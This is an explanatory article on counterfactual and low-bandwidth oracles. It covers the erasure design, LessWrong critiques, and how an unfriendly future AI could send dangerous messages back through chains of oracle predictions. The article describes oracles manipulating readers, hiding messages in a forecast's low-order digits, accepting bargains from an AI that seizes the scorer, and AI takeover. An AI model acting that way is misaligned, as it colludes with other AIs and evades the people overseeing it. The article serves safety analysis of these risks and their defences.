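# Dangerous messages from a future unfriendly AI through counterfactual oracles

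## What a counterfactual oracle is and why it seemed safe

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. The idea has long attracted people who worry about very capable AI, because a system with no robot arms, bank account or internet connection looks easier to control than one that acts on its own. But an oracle can still influence the world through people who read its answers and act on them. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Xavier O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle to address this problem. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by swaying its readers. Two years later, users of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, noticed that a hostile AI that does not yet exist might still reach people through such an oracle. Their argument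 depends on details of the design and on a question in decision theory.

### Manipulation by answers alone

Suppose an investor asks an oracle what a company's shares will be worth in a year, and the oracle's score rises with the accuracy of its forecast. A forecast of zero could score very well, because investors and customers could see it, lose confidence, and drive the company into bankruptcy. A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a critical 2019 LessWrong post, recounts this example from Armstrong. A forecast that comes true because people read it is a self-confirming prediction, and an oracle that accounts for the effects of its answers will tend to find such predictions.

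An oracle need not be malicious to have an incentive to influence events. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later post on the same problem, argues that accuracy scoring alone creates this incentive, because an oracle can raise its score by using its answers to make events more predictable. Long text answers give it considerable scope to do this. A sufficiently able oracle might write a message that persuades its reader to release it from confinement or to hand over the machinery that assigns the score.

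### The design step by step

The questioner, Alice, wants to know a quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer o. One round, or episode, runs as follows.

1. Alice asks about some F that she will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces o, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device that neither Alice nor the oracle can influence determines whether the erasure event E happens. Alice might set its probability at 1%.
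4. If E does not happen, the episode ends with a reward of zero, and Alice reads o.
5. If E happens, o stays hidden from every human being. The world runs on until F becomes measurable, an automatic system compares F with o, and the oracle collects its score.

The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what it really expects. For a single number, the obvious choice is minus the squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

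A little algebra gives the best answer. The expected reward is the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. The oracle cannot alter the probability, so only the expected score matters, and with squared error this comes to

−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

where E(F | E) is the expected value of F given the erasure event. If Alice were going to read the answer, an oracle could improve the variance term by writing something that made F easier to predict. In the erasure world, the course of events that follows an erasure, nobody reads anything, so the variance is out of reach and o affects only the squared term. That term vanishes when o = E(F | E). The oracle does best by stating the value to expect if nobody reads its answer.

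Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked whether any of this needed a reward function. Armstrong (2019) showed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it does not. A plain sequence predictor is enough if it receives a special signal for erasure and gives its best guess of the next observation on the assumption that the signal has arrived. If no information leaks, the oracle's prediction then has no effect on the probability of any observation. Armstrong also points out that the counterfactual answer is easier to interpret, because it describes what would have happened if people had not seen it. An ordinary predictor has to settle on a self-confirming value, which only someone with a very good understanding of the world could identify in advance. The difference between the predictor's outputs with and without the erasure signal can also serve as a measure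 of how manipulative the ordinary prediction would be.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem. They invented 26 companies and gave company number i a profit of 26 − i if an erasure occurred. If people read the oracle's prediction, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, a crude model of self-fulfilling optimism. The oracle, a small neural network with 128 hidden units, had to learn the profits from its score.

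The error on erasure events soon fell close to zero, but the error when people read the prediction stayed large, and no amount of further training would have removed it. Suppose a company's profit under erasure is 6. The trained oracle answers 6, people read it, and the profit turns out to be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The answer is correct for the erasure world but 1.8 too low for the world Alice lives in. If the oracle had been scored on what happens after publication, training would have moved its answer toward 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have been perfectly accurate, but only because publishing it raised the profit by 75%, from 6 to 10.5.

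So the design gives up accuracy about the actual world in exchange for a forecast that is not chosen to influence its reader. The experiment provides little evidence that this makes the oracle safe, because a network of this size could not have manipulated anyone under any reward scheme. It does confirm that a learner can learn the intended target from erasure events, but the case for safety at high levels of ability rests on the algebra and its assumptions.

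### What the design takes for granted

The automatic scorer has to be incorruptible. A commenter under *Problems with counterfactual oracles* objected that this moves the problem elsewhere, because the designers assume a machine that a superintelligence cannot subvert and then conclude that there will be no subversion. Nobody can check, either, since the design forbids people to look at the answer during an erasure. A reply in the thread proposed obtaining the target independently of the answer and then comparing the two with something very simple, such as a distance between numbers. This is fairly convincing for a profit forecast but less so for an answer in prose, where the scorer has to measure how similar two texts are, and a machine-learned measure is itself a program that a clever text might attack.

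The oracle must also care about only one episode. Otherwise, as a reader noted in the LessWrong discussion *Oracle paper*, it could cheat by answering every question with the same dangerous message and waiting for the usual case, in which no erasure occurs and Alice reads it. The defence is that the episode ends before Alice reads the message, so nothing she does afterwards can add to the reward. The reader asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would play nice, and the reply was that designers write the reward function and can make it episodic. They can, but whether a system trained on an episodic reward comes to care only about the episode is an empirical question about training, and a commenter under *Problems with counterfactual oracles* allowed that it might be a hard problem.

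A more practical worry is that if erasures are very rare, the oracle will seldom get useful feedback, and a long run of zeros from all the other episodes could teach it the wrong thing. Skipping the update on those episodes solves the problem of the zeros, but learning would still be slow. The design has a compensating advantage, which Christiano had described for a closely related scheme. The random draw comes after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot tell whether its answer will be scored or read by people. Good behaviour on the scored questions should therefore carry over to the rest.

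### Why Alice must not ask again

Armstrong and O'Rourke ruled out putting the same question to another oracle when an erasure leaves Alice without an answer. Suppose she has two counterfactual oracles, with erasure events E1 and E2, and consults Oracle 2 only if Oracle 1's answer is erased. Oracle 2 then reports E(F | E1, E2), the value to expect if she reads neither answer. Oracle 1 reports E(F | E1), the value to expect if she does not read its answer, though in most such cases she reads Oracle 2's.

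For the company whose profit is 6, Oracle 2 answers 6. If each erasure has a probability of 1%, Oracle 1 predicts a 99% chance that Alice will read that 6 and profit will rise to 7.8, so it answers about 7.78. Its forecast now includes the effect of an oracle's answer, which the design was meant to exclude. Adding more oracles to the line makes this worse. Ignoring the small chance of repeated erasures, the answers are 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, approaching the self-confirming value of 10.5.

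A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested letting the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers too, which would make the ban unnecessary. The objection was that the oracle would then be describing a very odd world. If each erasure has a 1% chance, three in a row have a one-in-a-million chance, and an Alice who never got an answer would probably be frustrated and act differently as a result. Her behaviour in that unlikely case would determine every answer she got in ordinary life. It seemed better to reduce the number of repeat questions.

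### The low-bandwidth alternative

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that people have already judged safe. Alice reads every answer, and the answers may well be self-confirming, but a choice among sixteen items carries only four bits, far too little for an argument or a computer program. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong gives the example of choosing which AI safety team to fund. The oracle names team A, the funder picks a team B at random, and the oracle gets its reward if the funder judges after a year that A has done better. Large questions have to be split into small ones, and Alice should verify each answer before asking the next question, or a harmful message could get through in instalments.

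### Acts, policies and counterfactual mugging

The one-episode condition relies on an unstated assumption about how the oracle reasons. Commenters on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* imagined an oracle that expects near-copies of itself to face similar questions later. If it chooses as though its decision also settles theirs, as functional decision theory recommends, it may have reason to help them even at the end of an episode. Several commenters concluded that the design needs an oracle that follows causal decision theory, or something close to it.

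Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes causing a good outcome from merely being evidence of one, and only what an act causes counts under CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how to calculate these effects with a causal diagram. The agent cuts the links from the causes of its act to the node for that act, sets the node to the act under consideration, and works out what changes downstream.

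The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it foresaw the agent taking both. CDT recommends taking both, since the prediction has already been made and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Yet an agent that could commit to a choice before the prediction would commit to taking only the opaque box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance the *ex ante* optimal policy. Defenders of CDT can grant that the disposition to take one box is worth cultivating and still hold that the act itself is irrational, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with some sympathy.

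Counterfactual mugging widens the difference between judging acts and judging policies. In Vladimir Nesov's original version, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Paying now gets you nothing, and you will not meet Omega again. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Nesov rules out a binding promise to pay, because you learn of the game only after the toss.

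The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that CDT refuses because paying can no longer cause the $10,000 to arrive. Updateless decision theory pays. It does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, which presupposes an earlier self able to foresee the situation. A well-known objection is that some other being might just as easily reward people who refuse. One commenter on Nesov's post calculated that if the other being also offers $10,000, paying Omega remains the better policy as long as the chance of meeting the other being instead is below about 33%. An updateless agent therefore has to consider how likely each kind of bargain was in the first place.

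The two camps are less distinct than they look. Cooper and colleagues discuss the suggestion that an agent facing Newcomb's predictor should suspect that it is a simulation the predictor is running. If the agent gives even odds to being the simulation, CDT favours taking one box by $499,500. The same reasoning favours paying Omega by $4,950. An agent can therefore follow CDT exactly and still pay for benefits in a branch it does not think of as its own, depending on whether it believes it might be a simulation.

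### What the guarantee leaves out

The algebra behind the counterfactual oracle shows that F is the same in all erasure worlds that differ only in what this oracle wrote. But companies, governments and other AIs still influence F between the answer and the scoring, and an accurate oracle has to report the result. That is what Alice wants when she asks for a profit figure. If she asks for a text, such as an article that somebody will publish next year, she reads the oracle's best guess at what an author in the erasure world would write, and that author may have aims of its own.

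## How a future AI could reach the present through a prediction

Armstrong opened his contest on 31 July 2019 and gave people a month to enter. *Contest* offered $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Commenters discovered the danger while looking for faults in their own and one another's entries.

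### Asking for text from the future

Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, suggested asking the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, from some future period. If the oracle's answer was erased, an automatic system would wait until the period ended, take the posts with the most votes, and score the oracle by how closely its answer resembled them. Usually the answer would not be erased, and researchers could read their own future work early. Wei Dai thought this was safe because they would see only the kind of thing they would have written anyway.

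Chris Leong asked what would happen if, in the world the oracle predicts, another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate the readers. The exchange ended with Wei Dai's reply that, if this was a realistic worry, the oracle could predict a more secure forum, such as one internal to a safety team.

The user cousin_it then entered a more general scheme. Alice resolves that if the oracle's answer stays hidden, she will wait a week and then write the most useful message she can to her past self. She asks the oracle to predict that message. It might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers, the locations of disasters or, if nothing limits its length, the whole internet. She could also reach further ahead by consulting another oracle at the end of the week and copying its answer into her message, and so on. cousin_it called this a "bucket brigade" and advised against it in the same comment.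 If keeping the answer hidden eventually led to an unfriendly AI (UFAI), that AI could hijack the chain of messages and make its own arrival much more likely.

Wei Dai replied that Leong had made a similar point, but that Wei Dai had not fully appreciated how general it was until then. The worry seemed to extend to imitations of humans and to schemes built on them. One of these is Christiano's counterfactual oversight, which also makes its random draw after the system has answered. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has people label the drawn cases and train the system on the labels, so that it learns to do what a human would have told it to do. Wei Dai also named quantilizers, which pick at random among the better actions in a human-like range, and iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person assisted by the model.

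All of these schemes rely on predicting what a person would say or do. If a UFAI is writing in that person's place when the system records the true answer, an accurate prediction will imitate the UFAI. The risk depends largely on the delay between the prediction and that recording. An overseer who labels a decision within the hour gives a UFAI at most an hour to appear and take over, while a forecast of next year's forum posts gives it about a year.

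### When the UFAI writes the answer

In the cases that Leong and cousin_it described, the oracle is honest. A UFAI arises in the erasure world and writes the text that the oracle has to predict. The oracle reports the text accurately, and Alice reads it when the UFAI does not yet exist. A better scoring rule would not help, because the dangerous text is the correct answer.

How often Alice would receive such a text depends on how the oracle handles uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a UFAI controls the text by the time the prediction falls due. An oracle that draws one answer at random from its forecast will give Alice the UFAI's text one time in a hundred. An oracle that names the single most likely text could be worse. Humans might write any of an enormous number of posts, so each exact human text has a tiny probability. A UFAI that wanted the oracle to predict its message would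 choose a text that is easy to predict, and that text could have a probability of nearly 1%, higher than any single human text. Scoring by similarity reduces this effect, since human posts on a subject resemble one another.

The oracle must also be able to predict what the UFAI would write. If the message contains the design of a powerful AI, an accurate prediction contains the design too. A weak predictor could produce something that looked like a technical paper, but the plans in it would not work.

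### When the UFAI controls the score

Armstrong replied in the thread with a link to a longer analysis, in which he credited cousin_it with finding the problem. His version differs because the UFAI offers the oracle a bargain. An oracle, O0, has to predict what the value of a variable, V0, will be in two days, and a UFAI will arise after one day. With days of the week added, the erasure world runs as follows.

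1. On Monday O0 gives its prediction, p0, and an erasure hides it.
2. On Tuesday people switch on a UFAI. It takes over everything, including V0 and the machine that holds the oracle.
3. On Wednesday the scorer compares V0 with p0. If p0 contains the right kind of message, the UFAI has already set V0 to match it, or has broken open the box and given the oracle the maximum reward.

The right kind of message would lead its readers to run a UFAI sooner. On Monday, O0 can predict the offer, so it has a reason to include the message. It cannot tell in advance whether its answer will be erased, so it writes the same thing on the 99 Mondays in a hundred when Alice reads the answer. People then run a UFAI, which Armstrong calls UFAI0, on Monday instead of Tuesday.

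The bargain exploits a gap in the design. An erasure hides the oracle's answer from people, but the machine has to store it until the scoring. A UFAI that has seized the machine can therefore read the answer and choose V0 based on it. A UFAI that could not read the answer would have to fix V0 in advance. O0 would then predict that value, and would again be an honest oracle reporting what a UFAI had written.

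Armstrong suggests that O0 might put the message in the less significant digits of its prediction, which would barely increase its expected error. Suppose V0 is a company's profit, and the oracle's forecast has a standard deviation of $500,000, which makes the expected squared error 2.5 × 10¹¹. Changing the last three digits moves the forecast by at most $999 and adds less than 10⁶ to that error. If a UFAI would reward the message by making the profit match the forecast exactly, the oracle gains on average if the chance of such a UFAI by Wednesday is more than about four in a million. Three digits carry only about ten bits, not much more than a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the danger is much greater when the answer is a long text.

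There is some reason to doubt that a trained oracle would accept the offer. Elsewhere in the *Contest* thread, Christiano objected to arguments that a model will behave in a certain way because doing so earns a high reward, and preferred to ask what kind of model training would find. An oracle is trained on past erasures, and no UFAI has rewarded it in any of them, so training has never reinforced accepting such a bargain. To accept, the oracle would have to care about reward in general, including reward from a source it had never encountered. If the UFAI instead writes the text that the oracle predicts, the oracle only needs to have learned to predict well, so the honest oracle is the more serious worry for systems trained on prediction.

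In September 2019, Wei Dai restated the problem of a hostile agent taking control of the oracle's score in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, calling it "Reward Takeover on Real Earth". An unfriendly government that gained control of the training data could play the same role, so the agent need not be an AI or exist in the future. The post also describes an oracle that comes to believe it is in a simulation whose operators will alter its training signal, and that gives answers to suit them. Wei Dai concluded that Armstrong's paper was wrong or misleading to describe both of its oracle designs as safe.

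### The bucket chain

With one oracle, the unfriendly AI in Armstrong's example reaches back only one day, but more oracles let it reach further. O1 answers on Sunday and also predicts two days ahead, and O2 does the same on Saturday.

| Oracle | Answers on | Scoring day | UFAI it can bargain with | UFAI its message brings about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | Monday | Wednesday | The original, on Tuesday | UFAI0, on Monday |
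| O1 | Sunday | Tuesday | UFAI0, on Monday | UFAI1, on Sunday |
| O2 | Saturday | Monday | UFAI1, on Sunday | UFAI2, on Saturday |

An erasure on Sunday hides O1's answer but not O0's, which people have a 99% chance of reading on Monday. O1 therefore expects UFAI0 to be running before O1's score is settled. The same leak appeared when Alice asked a second oracle her question, but here a UFAI exploits it. Erasures are also unlikely to stop the chain, because all three answers will almost never stay hidden at once.

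cousin_it thought that messages could work their way back from decades ahead. With two-day oracles that gain a day each, a decade would take about 3,650 links, and every one of them has to work. If each message succeeds nine times in ten, a chain of ten links succeeds only about 35% of the time. Oracles that look a year ahead need far fewer links to cover the same distance, so they make a stronger chain.

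According to Armstrong, the chain works only if the prediction horizons overlap, though they need not be two days long, and each UFAI has enough time and power to affect what an earlier oracle is predicting. Each message also has to produce a UFAI, or make one more likely, within the horizon of the oracle before it. A message that only helps create a UFAI years later breaks the chain, because an oracle's goals don't extend past its horizon.

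The chain also needs a UFAI to start it. One would have to arise at some point even if every oracle had answered honestly, and it would have to be willing to help itself in a world other than its own. On this analysis, the chain can make a UFAI arrive earlier but cannot create one, though this conclusion changes if oracles bargain with each other. A friendly AI might also use the chain, which Armstrong considered much less serious.

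### What the UFAI has to pay

Armstrong credits Wei Dai with adding the condition that the UFAI must be willing to help itself in another world. The UFAI that makes the offer exists in the erasure world, where nobody read the message. It gives something up there whenever it helps the oracle, and the benefit goes to a UFAI in the world where Alice did read the answer. It is in the same position as the person whom Omega asks for $100 in *Counterfactual Mugging*. The random draw replaces the coin, and the oracle replaces Omega, since it predicts whether the UFAI will help and passes on the benefit if so.

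Let the probability of erasure be 0.01. Let c be what the UFAI gives up in the erasure world, g what it gains elsewhere if the message works, and q the chance that the message works. Judged before the draw, a policy of paying is worthwhile if

0.99·q·g > 0.01·c

Nesov's coin was fair, but here the draw favours the UFAI 99 times in 100. Even if g only equals c, the policy benefits the UFAI on average once q is above about 1%. The value of c is probably small as well, because an AI that has taken over everything can spare the effort of adjusting one number. The gain, g, is harder to estimate. The UFAI was going to arise on Tuesday anyway, so g is only the value of starting earlier. A single day may be worth little, unless it lets the UFAI forestall a rival or act before people can stop it.

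If a UFAI already knows it is in the erasure world and judges each act by its effects there, paying is worth −c to it, whatever the values of q and g. The case for refusing is also stronger here than in Nesov's thought experiment, because his agent existed before the toss and can ask what it would have wanted then. The UFAI did not exist until Tuesday, the day after the draw, so to reason the same way it would have to adopt a point of view it never held.

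It might still give up c if, like the agent facing Newcomb's predictor, it suspects that it is a simulation. The oracle may have to simulate the UFAI on Monday to answer, and the simulated UFAI's choice causally affects what Alice reads. Suppose the UFAI thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, and cares about the world outside the simulation. Ordinary causal reasoning then favours giving up c if 0.99·q·g > c. The product q·g has to be a hundred times larger than under the updateless policy, but the UFAI no longer needs an unusual decision theory.

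In either case, an oracle that follows causal decision theory and cares only about the current episode would still accept the bargain, because the UFAI reads the answer stored in the machine and the reward follows within the erasure world, before the episode ends. Safeguards against oracles that cooperate with later copies of themselves therefore do not rule out the bargain.

A UFAI has reason to give up resources only if the AI that people build earlier shares its goals. This is easy to arrange when the message reaches back a single day, because the program is probably almost finished and the message only has to persuade someone to run it now. Decades earlier, the program does not exist, and a message that only made people hurry might produce an AI with different goals. The message would have to convey the UFAI's goals along with the design, and each AI in the chain would have to do the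 same for the one before it. The UFAI must also care about what happens outside its own world, or its g is zero.

Wei Dai's condition matters less when the UFAI writes the text that an honest oracle predicts. A UFAI that writes a message specifically for readers in another world still has to care about that world, though changing a few paragraphs may take it almost no effort. But it may have no such readers in mind. It might write forum posts to persuade the people around it to give it more computing power, and the oracle would pass those posts to Alice as an accurate forecast. This is enough to raise Leong's question. The posts would probably be less effective on Alice, since the UFAI wrote them for people who lived later and might have been asking them to run software that she does not have.

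### A milder version for short lists

Low-bandwidth oracles face a related problem. In an entry called "Consequentialist", Wei Dai proposed that people list possible actions, let the oracle pick the one with the best consequences, and carry it out. After some time, a group of judges would rate the results and reward the oracle accordingly. cousin_it pointed out that if an unfriendly AI was about to arise and one of the options would stop it, the oracle could recommend a different option that lets the unfriendly AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward.

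This is milder because the oracle can only choose among options people have already thought of. If every option leaves the UFAI equally free, the oracle has nothing to offer it. However, the UFAI can keep its side of the bargain more easily because Alice reads every answer, so it rewards the oracle in the same world in which it benefited. By then it has already won, though, and gains nothing further by doing so. Questions about AI are the most vulnerable to this kind of bargain. In Armstrong's example of choosing a safety team to fund, an oracle that expected a UFAI within the year would have a reason to name a team that was unlikely to hinder the UFAI.

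### Whether to use such oracles at all

cousin_it concluded that high-bandwidth oracles, the kind that give long answers, "shouldn't be used", and submitted this to the contest as an entry. The earlier comment had put it as a rule: the more the risk of a UFAI grows, the less people should use oracles. That is an awkward rule to follow, since people would most want help with safety research when the risk was high.

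cousin_it was especially worried about a project to build friendly AI that relied on oracles. The predictions come from worlds in which the oracles are silent, and in those worlds the project has lost its main tool, so a UFAI is more likely there than in the world where people read the answers. How much more likely depends on what an erasure removes. Losing one answer in a hundred would hardly slow a large project, but losing all of them for a year might ruin it.

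Wei Dai found the conclusion "too categorical" and thought that using such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances, depending on the probabilities. Suppose research with oracles would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 12%. People should then use the oracles if dangerous messages add three percentage points to the risk, but not if they add ten. Nobody in the thread estimated these probabilities. cousin_it agreed that oracles might still be the best option, and also agreed with Wei Dai about counterfactual mugging, so they disagreed less by the end than the original entry suggests.

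*Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (Armstrong, 2019) reminded people of the deadline, and Wei Dai replied by suggesting that future contests reserve some of the money for comments that point out flaws. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* announced the winners in June 2020. For finding the bucket chain, cousin_it received $150, half of the money for ideas that did not quite work. Four others, including Christiano, received smaller awards. Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual oracles outright and shared the low-bandwidth prize, for a proposal to detect crimes, with William_S, who had suggested having an oracle criticise plans for building safe AI. Armstrong thought the best counterfactual oracle entries had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves, but that kind of question lets a UFAI write the answer.

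## The proposed defences and how well they hold

Armstrong's analysis lists half a dozen defences, though he thought none was a clean solution. Commenters on *Contest* suggested several more. Most of the proposals break up the bucket chain, but fewer help when a UFAI is already going to appear within a single oracle's prediction horizon. Some also work against only one of the two routes, either an honest oracle reporting a UFAI's text or an oracle writing a message for a reward.

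### Preventing future UFAIs

If no UFAI ever arises, none can send a dangerous message. Armstrong calls this the best solution if people can achieve it, but it is little help to anyone who wants to use oracles to prevent a UFAI. This solution also requires that no UFAI arises in the erasure world, where nobody reads the oracle's answer, so a safety project that would succeed with an oracle's advice but fail without it is still exposed to dangerous messages.

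Armstrong adds that an oracle can have a reason to help an unfriendly AI even when a friendly one is more likely to arrive first. Suppose the friendly AI has a 90% chance of arriving first and the unfriendly one has a 10% chance. The oracle still has a reason to help the unfriendly AI if only that AI would reward an oracle in the erasure world for a message that is useful elsewhere. Another commenter hoped that many possible UFAIs would compete for the oracle's help and their influences would cancel out. But an oracle that wants the highest expected reward can choose the best offer, so competition may only determine which UFAI benefits.

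### Horizons of a few minutes

Armstrong also suggests oracles that look only a few minutes ahead. A UFAI would then have only those few minutes to arise, take over, and reward the oracle. More generally, he thinks people could allow longer answers when the horizon is shorter.

If a UFAI has a 1% chance of arising in a given year, spread evenly over the year, the chance that it arises in a particular ten-minute window is about one in five million. If Alice asked a question every ten minutes all year, the total risk would again be 1%, but any UFAI behind a message would already have been only minutes from arising. A chain of such oracles would also be very fragile. If each link gains five minutes, a message needs about 105,000 links to reach back a year. Even if each link works 99.99% of the time, the whole chain works about one time in 37,000.

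Under this rule, Alice can no longer ask about next year's profits or research, but she can still ask what an expert would write in ten minutes. She can adopt the rule without anyone else's agreement, though other people's long-range oracles could still cause a UFAI to emerge early enough to fall within her ten minutes. cousin_it expected longer ranges to tempt people because they offer more power.

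### Separating the oracles

Armstrong proposes a stronger erasure condition to close the leak between oracles, which the chain exploits. An oracle whose horizon runs from date d to date d′ should predict what would happen if nobody read its own message or any message that another oracle publishes between those dates. In the earlier example, Sunday's oracle would then describe a world in which nobody reads Monday's answer, so no UFAI would appear on Monday to bargain with it. Monday's oracle still has the original UFAI within its horizon, so the single-step attack remains possible.

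Training on this condition requires such joint erasures to happen. If each oracle has an independent 1% chance of erasure, an oracle with one other in its horizon gets a score once in 10,000 questions, and one with two others once in a million. A shared random draw that erases all their answers together would keep the chance of a score at 1%, but every owner would have to use it.

Somebody also has to specify which oracles the condition covers, and a secret one could keep the chain going. A commenter on *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, a later post by Armstrong, suggested that instead of relying on a list, each oracle could search its simulation of the world for computations with the same logical structure as itself and delete their outputs. This should catch copies, but the commenter suspected that two oracles of different types could still be dangerous together.

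Joint erasure can also make the predictions useless. The user evhub received $50 for one contest entry, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. In that entry, a human answers a hard question after an erasure by asking the oracle easier subquestions, which the oracle learns to answer in the same way. If there is also an erasure for every subquestion, people have to do all the work by hand. With ten subquestions to each question and five levels, they would face 100,000 questions at the lowest level. Wei Dai objected that people would run out of resources, so the oracle would have no useful answer to predict. Evhub had suggested approximations, such as raising the chance of erasure with each subquestion, but agreed that the objection was a good point.

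cousin_it's worry about safety projects that rely on oracles applies here too, so joint erasure could stop the chain while making a UFAI more likely within a single horizon.

A simpler way to break the chain is to agree on a date that no oracle's horizon covers. If the date is 1 January 2030, an oracle that answers in October 2029 must receive its score by the end of December. A UFAI that arises in February 2030 can influence an oracle that answers in January, but that influence cannot pass back to oracles that answer in 2029. Armstrong notes that all earlier oracles are then safe if no UFAI arises before the date without an oracle's help.

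The agreement works only if everyone keeps to it, because a single oracle that answers in December and receives its score in March would bridge the gap. cousin_it saw a similar problem with a stricter rule, under which nobody uses an oracle while within the prediction range of another. That rule needs worldwide coordination, and following it protects only people in the past. People today are safe only if later people also follow it, and they may have strong reasons to break it.

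### Pausing after an erasure

cousin_it later settled on a less restrictive rule. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that looks N days ahead, people stop using oracles for N days. At all other times they can use them as often as they like. The erasure world then contains no new answers from other oracles, so the chain stops, and the reward does not depend on several rare events coinciding.

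*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) rules out only repeats of the same question. The pause proposed by cousin_it extends the ban to all questions.

The oracle's owner could buy "erasure insurance" to compensate clients for the pause, an idea from the discussion of another contest entry. The policy pays out only after an erasure. If the chance of erasure is 1%, a fair premium for $10 million of cover is $100,000.

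The share of time lost to pauses depends on how people use the oracle. Someone who asks one question a day will have an erasure after about 100 days of use. Pauses then take up about 23% of the time with a 30-day horizon and 78% with a one-year horizon. Reducing the chance of erasure from 1% to 0.1% lowers the 78% to 27%, but the oracle then gets a tenth as much feedback. The rule also becomes unworkable if many owners make their random draws separately. A thousand owners each asking one question a day would have about ten erasures a day, and if every erasure triggered a worldwide pause, the pause would never end. The owners would need a shared draw here too.

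The pause does not protect against a UFAI that arises without any oracle's help and influences a single prediction. cousin_it had raised this concern before proposing the rule. Someone replied in the thread that the insurance money might, in principle, give its owner enough power to halt advanced AI research in the erasure world. If a month's halt cost $100 billion, the premium would be $1 billion per question, and money alone probably could not secure a worldwide halt.

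### Forward-looking AIs

A forward-looking UFAI, one that cares only about the effects of its own actions, has no reason to reward an oracle for helping a UFAI in another world. Armstrong suggests making all potential UFAIs forward-looking, if people have some control over them. He points to an earlier idea for preventing acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other).

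*Acausal trade barriers* illustrates the idea with two AIs. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. Each can make one item that it values or ten that the other values. They reason in the same way, so each expects the other to make the same choice, and both make ten items for the other. To break the deal, designers let an almost certain event X switch Clippy on and change what it maximises from the number of paperclips, p, to

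p′ = p − E(p | not X)

The subtracted term is the number of paperclips expected if Clippy is never switched on. Stapley cannot tell whether Clippy is on, so it would make ten paperclips either way. Trading therefore gives Clippy 10 − 10 = 0, while making its own paperclip gives it 1 − 0 = 1, so Clippy stops trading.

The barrier fails if Stapley can check whether Clippy is on. Stapley then makes paperclips only when Clippy is on, so the subtracted term falls to zero and trading is worth 10 again. An oracle with this barrier could still bargain with a UFAI, because the UFAI can read the stored answer. Armstrong conceded in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that his method fails for a similar reason when oracles trade with each other through a UFAI, since that UFAI can probably see what they did.

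The barrier is more promising when applied to the UFAI. The oracle writes its message before it can observe whether the UFAI gets switched on, so any benefit in the other world would cancel out in the UFAI's calculation. But developers would have to build the barrier into every AI that might take over, including those they have already failed to give the right goals. A UFAI that judges acts by their effects might also reward the oracle if it suspects it is inside the oracle's simulation. If the UFAI writes text only to influence the people around it, an honest oracle will pass that text on even though the UFAI is entirely forward-looking.

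### Guarding the oracle

Armstrong also suggests shutting down the oracle, with no reward or a negative one, if a takeover seems imminent. To stop the shutdown, the UFAI would have to capture an off switch that people designed for a different machine, and do so before the oracle's horizon ends. Armstrong thinks this may be easier to prevent than the usual worry, an AI disabling its own off switch.

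A guard also changes what the oracle predicts. If the reward for a shutdown is the same whatever the oracle wrote, only the remaining cases affect its choice, and with squared-error scoring its best answer becomes E(F | E, no shutdown). Suppose there is a 1% chance that a UFAI writes the text, and the guard shuts the oracle down in 90% of those cases. The UFAI's share of the forecast then falls to about 0.1%, which helps even if the oracle is honest. But the designers have to choose the shutdown reward carefully. A perfect forecast has a squared error of zero, so a shutdown with zero reward would be as good for the oracle as a perfect score. A UFAI could then reward the oracle just by triggering the guard.

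The guard prevents the oracle from warning of the events that trigger it. Wei Dai noticed the same limitation in a *Contest* entry that asked for predictions of crimes, because the oracle would never predict a crime that disabled its scoring system. A reply suggested measuring the danger indirectly. After an erasure, people choose at random how much to spend on defence that week, and the oracle predicts their choice. Suppose they are equally likely to choose a small or a large budget, and attackers destroy the oracle 40% of the time with the small budget and 10% with the large one. The large budget then accounts for 60% of the cases in which the oracle survives, so the oracle would reveal the threat by giving the large budget a 60% chance instead of 50%.

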